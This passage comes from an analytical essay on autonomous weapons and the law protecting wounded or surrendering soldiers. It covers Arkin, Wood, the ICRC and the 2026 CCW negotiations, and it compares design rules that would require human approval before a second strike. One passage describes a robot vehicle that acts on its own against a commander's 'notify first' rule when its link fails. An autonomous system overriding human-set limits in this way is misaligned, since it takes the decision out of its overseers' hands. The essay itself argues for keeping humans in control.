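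By the standard in that footnote, an attacker could not send in the drone from his own example unless it could recognise men it had already wounded. The drone finds soldiers by their combat dress, which a soldier still wears after he has been shot or has raised his hands. A bomb kills everyone in one explosion, but a drone with a gun goes from room to room and may come across the men it has wounded.

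Wood also argues that the duty to recognise the wounded varies with what an attacker can see. He relies on the Rendulic rule, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which soldiers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before shooting. A pilot who strafes the same trench repeatedly has almost no chance of telling who was wounded in earlier passes, so his legal duty to recognise them is weaker.

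Applied to autonomous weapons, this could reward an army for buying poor sensors. Wood answers that a weapon's limitations determine where an army may use it and excuse nobody. He is right, but this leaves few lawful uses for a stationary weapon with poor sensors that shoots at people repeatedly. He is less convincing when he says that military necessity must be balanced against proportionality in such cases, because Article 41 forbids deliberate attacks on helpless people however useful the attacks would be.

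Wood and the ICRC agree that legal duties bind people, not machines. They disagree about what a person must know when switching a weapon on. Wood would ask whether the weapon is predictable enough for the mission, while the ICRC wants the user to be satisfied that every strike will be lawful. Suppose tests show that a robot spares 95 of every 100 helpless men. A commander who knows this may have met Wood's requirement, but he can't be satisfied that every strike will be lawful, because he knows nothing about the particular man the robot will face.

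For follow-up attacks on people, the ICRC has the better argument. Under Article 41, the question is whether the attacker should have recognised that the particular person attacked was helpless, and an attacker can know a success rate without recognising anyone's condition. Wood could reply that ships' crews already rely on instruments to recognise targets, but they do so mainly for missiles, which have no protected status to overlook.

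### Arkin's claim that robots could behave better

Arkin argues that robots should be judged against soldiers, who he thinks set a low standard. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (Arkin, 2013), he argued that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and that armies might then have a moral duty to use them. Trabucco and Heller likewise argue that if machines complied better, banning them would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing.

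Arkin gives several reasons for expecting robots to do better than soldiers. The most important one, once an enemy has been hit, is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether a fallen man is still a threat may shoot because he could be killed if he wrongly holds his fire. A robot can follow a "first-do-no-harm" strategy and wait. It also has no anger to act on, and its designers can try to avoid the human habit of fitting new information to existing beliefs. Some researchers blame that habit for the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

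A robot could also drive up to the man and push his rifle out of reach, which would be very dangerous for a soldier to do. If it did this reliably, it would save some wounded people whom a frightened patrol would have shot.

Arkin listed recognising people who are hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges" that researchers still had to solve. He expected robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations disarmament office, he estimated that battlefield use of ethical software was probably "a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

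### Who can afford to wait

Much of the advantage that Arkin describes comes from the robot being unmanned, not from it being autonomous. The operator of a remotely controlled robot is out of danger too, and can watch a fallen man for just as long. Autonomy lets the robot keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and removes the operator who might want revenge. The second advantage matters because drone pilots in Ukraine have killed wounded men from a safe distance.

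Fear also does little to explain some of the clearest unlawful follow-up attacks. Blackman's prisoner was already disarmed, and Admiral Bradley's forces faced no reported threat from two men on a piece of wreckage. In *Smoke Them*, Fisk describes an American helicopter pilot in Iraq who reported that a man on the ground was wounded, was told "Hit him, hit the truck and him", and fired.

A robot that could refuse such an order might have saved that man. But Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want robots to refuse orders, and a robot that always obeyed would have fired just as the pilot did. Its lack of anger would not help if the people giving the orders were willing to kill the wounded.

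A commander also has to choose how long the robot waits before firing again at someone it has shot. The choice is easy when the robot is alone, because the worst result is a wrecked machine. But suppose it is escorting ten soldiers across a field when it shoots a man, who falls beside his rifle. If the commander has programmed it to wait ten seconds, the soldiers are at risk during that time. If one of them dies, the commander will have to tell a family that the robot could have fired but was programmed not to, so many commanders would set a much shorter wait.

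Arkin's own standard could allow a robot a shorter wait before it fires on an enemy who may be disabled. He wants robots to obey the law better than people "without mission performance erosion", and waiting often makes a mission slower or more dangerous. An enemy who learned that the robots waited could also play dead and then destroy them. A commander running out of robots might then shorten the wait even when no soldiers were nearby.

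The soldiers could reduce the conflict by taking cover while the robot stood in the open and watched. This is a sensible use of an expendable machine, and it recovers most of the benefit Arkin promises. It works badly when the robot is guarding people who cannot move, such as patients in a field hospital.

### Soldiers in the power of a superior machine

Arkin's robot can take the risk of sparing people, and Umbrello and Wood argued in 2021 that a sufficiently powerful robot would often be legally required to spare them. People in the enemy's power are hors de combat and may not be attacked, and Umbrello and Wood thought that soldiers would increasingly be in the power of the robots they fought. By their reasoning, improving a robot's armour would reduce the number of people it could lawfully attack, because a heavily armoured robot meets more people who cannot harm it than a light drone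 does.

Suppose a bullet has broken a man's leg but he is still holding his rifle. On this theory, a light robot may fire at him again because he could shoot out its camera. An armoured robot on its own must spare him because his rifle cannot damage it, but it may fire if an engineer, whom he could shoot, is walking beside it. The robot's software would therefore need to track where its own side's people were, as well as assess the man's condition.

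An autonomous weapon would also need to know who controlled the area. Umbrello and Wood contrast capturing a city such as Mosul with holding it afterwards. During the battle, outmatched fighters can still harm civilians, so they remain targets. Once an army holds the city, arguably everyone in it is in the army's power. Control of a district can change daily, and commanders would have to change the weapons' settings just as often.

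If the robot ordered the man with the broken leg to throw away his rifle and he refused, he would lose his protection, like the Iraqi platoon in the Tanker case. The designer would have to allow for a man who was deafened by an explosion or did not understand the order, since his silence could look like a refusal.

Much of this argument depends on the ICRC commentary's statement, which the 2021 paper relied on, that a defenceless adversary is hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. In 2026 Wood called that position arguably incorrect. He now says that a person is truly defenceless only if the enemy has detained him or he is incapacitated, because even a hopelessly outmatched soldier can choose to go on fighting.

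The later view fits what armies do. Under it, an army does not lose the right to attack healthy riflemen by building a robot they cannot hurt. It is a weaker objection to the claim about the man with the broken leg, because he is wounded and may be unable to defend himself against this particular robot.

### Responsibility and dignity after the first hit

*Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, lists gaps in accountability and moral objections to machines taking lives among the main issues. On accountability, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to a weapon's deployment.

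An autonomous weapon's killing of a helpless man could breach Article 41 without anyone having committed a war crime under Additional Protocol I. The Protocol's criminal provision covers only an attacker who knows that the target is hors de combat, as Blackman did. When a robot fires a second burst at a wounded man, there may be no person who knows that the man exists. The commander who activated it knew at most that it would probably shoot some helpless people, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

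Machines could also make some crimes easier to detect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* notes that a robot built to Arkin's design would warn an operator that going ahead might be a war crime. According to Communications of the ACM, the system would also send a message to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Blackman could not have told such software to keep quiet, as he told his patrol.

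The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights organisations, objects mainly that letting machines kill is incompatible with human dignity. A wounded man who cannot move depends entirely on his enemy's restraint, and a machine does not understand what he would lose by being killed. Even so, he would probably prefer a machine that reliably spared him to a soldier who did not. The objection has some force if the machine shoots him, but hardly any if it holds its fire.

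### Letting a machine stop but not attack again

A middle position would let a machine decide by itself to stop attacking a person, but only a human could decide to attack that person again. The law supports this distinction because an attack requires a lawful target, whereas soldiers rarely need a legal justification for holding fire. A machine that stops too early may endanger someone, but it does not unlawfully kill the person it was attacking.

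This arrangement would partly meet the ICRC's demand for human legal assessment, since a person would look at the wounded man before each further attack. It would also narrow the gap in criminal responsibility, because a person who saw that the man was helpless and approved the attack anyway would have the knowledge that the Protocol requires. People could still approve unlawful attacks, as the boat strike suggests, but a court could try them for it.

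Arkin's ethical governor already holds fire unless it has an obligation to attack. Arkin said in UNODA that this obligation must come from a human commander, but the commander can impose it before the mission. The middle position would require, after the first hit, a new decision about whether to attack that man again.

The hardest case is an enemy who recovers and becomes a threat again. Suppose a robot at a roadblock shoots a man, who falls and lies still, and the robot stops firing. A minute later he wakes and reaches for his rifle. If the robot is alone, it alerts an operator, who may need several seconds to look and decide. The man may wreck the robot in that time, but an army can reasonably accept that loss. If alert soldiers are standing beside the robot, they can see him and shoot him themselves.

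The difficult case is when the soldiers are asleep in a house behind the robot and relying on it to protect them. Once the man has the rifle in his hands, he could fire within half a second, and no remote operator could approve a shot that quickly. One of the sleeping soldiers might die because of the rule.

If the designer let the robot fire at once when a fallen man endangers people, the robot would have to decide whether his hand was moving towards the rifle or his wound. The middle position is meant to leave that decision to a human. It would be better to keep a human sentry awake wherever people depend on the robot. This makes the robot somewhat less useful, but armies already post sentries.

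A broken radio link creates another problem. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, before taking any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, the detour would add 7%, and the robot's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he hears about it. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the sort of initiative commanders want from human subordinates.

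This is sensible for an ambulance. A weapon that worked the same way might override the rule "do not fire again without approval" when nobody answered, and a commander who disapproved afterwards could not undo the death. The rule therefore has to hold even when the link fails. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link, which would prevent the weapon from firing again at anyone it had already hit.

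The designer would also have to define "again" and limit the length of the first burst. Otherwise a robot could keep firing until everyone was dead and never reach a second decision. The Ninth Circuit majority feared something similar, that police officers would shoot faster to avoid reassessing.

Like the ten-second rule, it would miss people whom another weapon had wounded. An army could require human approval before the robot fired at anyone lying down, whatever had put them there. Software can detect that posture much more easily than incapacity. But infantry under fire spend much of their time lying down, so the robot would need permission to shoot at many of the healthy soldiers shooting at it.

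## Proposed limits on autonomous weapons and follow-up attacks

No treaty specifically requires human approval before a robot fires at a person lying down, though an army could adopt that rule itself. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text, and in November the treaty's parties allowed two more years to develop it into an instrument.

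### What the experts agreed

The experts met for 30 days over three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. They adopted their text by consensus on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The group's working draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Several of the measures it recommended affect what a weapon may do after its first hit. States should:

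- have a human assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning;
- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" give it a way to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

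The draft did not define an engagement. A limit of ten engagements could mean ten tanks or ten strikes on one tank, and a long burst that wounds a man and then kills him might count as a single engagement. The draft also did not specify when the human legal assessment must take place. A commander could complete it before activating the weapon, so nobody would have to look at the target between the first strike and the second.

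The draft expressly prohibited attacks on civilians but had no matching rule for people who are hors de combat. They would still have had protection, because the draft also prohibited any use of these weapons that breaks the law of war, which includes Article 41. But that general rule also covers civilians, and the drafters still named them separately. The omission could matter in testing, because engineers who worked from the draft's list might measure how often a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers but not how often it shoots soldiers who have surrendered.

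When In den Bosch presented the adopted text to a preparatory meeting the following week, he said it still specifies how people are to exercise control and judgement, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The day before adoption, he had told the experts that the control measures were essentially those in the group's 2023 report, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). That report called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Such limits have therefore probably survived, but it is less certain that the cap on the number of engagements has. Neither his presentation nor Human Rights Watch's summary mentions a rule on people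 who are hors de combat.

The experts made several late cuts, removing references to the weapons' design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening widely supported provisions. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

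The loss of predictability matters for trained models because their users may be unable to tell which wounded men the weapon will shoot. Ukraine's delegate had argued that any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable system. The British delegate explained that "traceable", in engineering, means that people can reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output (another United Nations transcript from the same week). If a robot fired a second burst at a wounded man, investigators could use that information to find out whether it had classified him as dangerous or failed to detect that he was down.

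The definition of an autonomous weapon may leave another gap. Shortly before adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of "specific group of targets" (United Nations transcript of 4 September). He drew much the same line as the American directive, under which a particular formation picked out by the attackers is a specific group but a category of target is not. This implies that a system sent against a specific group may not count as an autonomous weapon. A drone ordered to attack one identified infantry squad might fall outside the text, even if it decided alone whether to fire again at men who had fallen. The operator would have chosen the squad while all its members were standing, and that choice does not establish whether each man may still be attacked a minute later.

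### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the treaty's Review Conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They wanted a protocol within a year, as did the campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). By September, 76 states had supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

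The United States proposed that the experts spend five years on a non-binding instrument. According to Actualno's *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek's coverage, the United States argued that existing law already applies to these weapons and that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the states that ratified it. In its paper, the United States added that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians.

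The argument about speed is reasonable for technical standards, such as how to test a sensor in smoke. It is a weaker objection to a rule protecting helpless people, because the duty to spare them does not change with each new weapon model. The claim about civilians may be true, but a weapon that is very good at avoiding civilians could still shoot soldiers who have surrendered.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On the opening day in November, it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Israel also opposed binding rules.

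Britain, Germany and France supported negotiations but had not decided whether the result should be legally binding (Moise, 2026, *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva*). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

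Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* reports that the talks ended at about five in the morning on 21 November. The new mandate gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before in a UN General Assembly committee. However, opponents can veto negotiations in the CCW, and they include countries that are developing the weapons.

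### What the ICRC's two limits would remove

In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the experts' July draft as a basis for negotiation but proposed two additions. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The July draft had no such restriction, although the December draft had limited these weapons to "military objects".

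Under the ban on weapons triggered by people, a machine would not have to decide whether a particular person is hors de combat, so neither the ten-second rule nor any of its revisions would be needed. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants a similar ban, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

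The ICRC acknowledges that its additions would go beyond existing law in places. The ban would rule out some uses that might be lawful, including the robot guarding sleeping soldiers at a roadblock, however well it recognised surrender. Anyone who expects machines to become better than soldiers at sparing the helpless will see this as a serious drawback, though it is easier to accept if a human sentry can do the same job.

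Restricting the other weapons to military objectives by nature removes the need to judge whether an object is still in military use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change use in this way. The restriction would also bar autonomous weapons from targeting civilian merchant ships and smuggling boats, so a person would have to decide on each strike against them.

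Neither limit addresses what happens when a tank's crew climbs out. A weapon that searches for tanks satisfies both, because a tank is a military objective by nature and the target profile does not represent people. The tank still matches the profile when its crew stand beside it with their hands up, so a second strike may kill people who are hors de combat even though the weapon never aimed at them.

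The user therefore still has to judge whether another strike would bring a definite military advantage and how much weight to give the people nearby. The ICRC and the American manual disagree about that weight. The problem is smaller in the air because a pilot who ejects is soon well away from the aircraft.

One precaution would be a sensor that makes the weapon hold fire if it detects people outside a damaged tank. The ICRC's wording appears to allow this, since it prohibits using a person's presence to trigger an attack, not to stop one. The sensor would not have to determine whether those people were surrendering. But a crew could exploit it by leaving one man outside while the others kept firing, and it would not detect a wounded man still inside.

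### National policies

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Exemptions from this approval include certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by striking objects.

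The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is close to a stopping rule, but it depends on what the commander intended. If the commander had authorised repeated attacks on anyone matching a profile, the rule would not require the weapon to stop merely because one of them had fallen. The deadline for the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 passed in September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

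Just before the experts adopted their text, Türkiye's delegate said that references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. In Türkiye's view, the text also allows autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised beforehand.

That exception could matter after a first hit. A robot that fires again because a wounded man has reached for his rifle could be protecting itself, and the army could say that a human approved this before the mission. The argument is reasonable for a robot shooting down a drone that is about to hit it, but applied to a wounded man, it would return the hardest judgement to the machine. A rule meant to require a new human decision would have to state that earlier authorisation is not enough.

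### Four ways to limit a second strike

The designs below could form part of a treaty, a national policy or a single unit's orders. They are compatible, so an army could build several into the same weapon.

| Design | Error it reduces | Error it increases | If the communications link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strike per activation | Hitting people whom the first strike disabled | Leaving a damaged target able to fight | The weapon still stops, but the user may not learn what it hit |
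| Fresh human approval before any follow-up attack | Attacking someone an operator can see is helpless | Responding too late to a recovering threat | The weapon must hold fire, so jamming protects dangerous people too |
| Stopping by default | Attacking again on doubtful evidence | Sparing people who play dead and vehicles that still work | The weapon still stops, but an operator cannot order it to resume |
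| Time and area limits | Striking after circumstances have changed | Leaving a threat alone once time runs out or it crosses the boundary | A timer on board still works, but area limits may fail if the enemy also disrupts navigation |

A munition that explodes on impact already meets a one-strike limit. But the user can defeat the limit's purpose by launching two at the same tank, because the second may arrive while the crew is climbing out. The limit therefore protects crews mainly when someone looks at the target between activations. For a gun, one strike would have to mean a fixed number of rounds.

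Requiring human approval works only if the operator sees enough to make a real decision. An image may be several seconds old by the time the weapon fires, and the man in it may have since raised his hands. The approval should apply to one person or vehicle, expire after a few seconds, and lapse if the target visibly changes its behavior. The December draft also included a request for states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Showing the operator the fallen man before the software's recommendation could help.

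Stopping by default requires less of the sensors because the weapon can stop when a person falls or a tank stops moving, without establishing whether the person is incapacitated. An operator could then order another attack. Letting the weapon resume by itself after a hostile act would bring back the difficulty of defining a hostile act.

A treaty could sensibly require this default for people and crewed vehicles, but not for incoming missiles. A missile has no one aboard to spare, and a ship's gun that stopped firing at the first doubtful sign of damage would endanger the ship's crew.

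Time limits deal better with slow changes than with fast ones. If the robot that wounds five soldiers in the first hour of a twelve-hour night could be activated for only an hour at a time, someone would have to decide eleven more times whether to switch it on again, and could check for wounded men or arriving medics. But the robot may fire its second burst seconds after its first, so an hourly check would not prevent it. Shortening the activation to ten seconds would help, but it would make the robot almost as demanding to run as a remotely controlled one.

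Area limits can make it less risky to spare a wounded man, by keeping the weapon to places where no friendly troops or civilians depend on it. But they do not help the weapon recognise him either.

Jamming is a particular difficulty because armies want autonomous weapons partly for their ability to keep fighting without a radio link. Because the December draft's provision on deactivation uses "and/or", a state could satisfy it with only a remote off switch, which would be useless once the link failed. A state could also satisfy it with only an onboard timer, which would still work but might let the weapon keep firing until the time ran out. A weapon that may have to fire at people or crewed vehicles needs both, along with a rule that silence from the operator never counts as approval.

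Under that rule, a robot that lost its link after hitting a man would stop attacking him and wait for an answer until its timer switched it off. Until then, it could still make a first strike on another lawful target.
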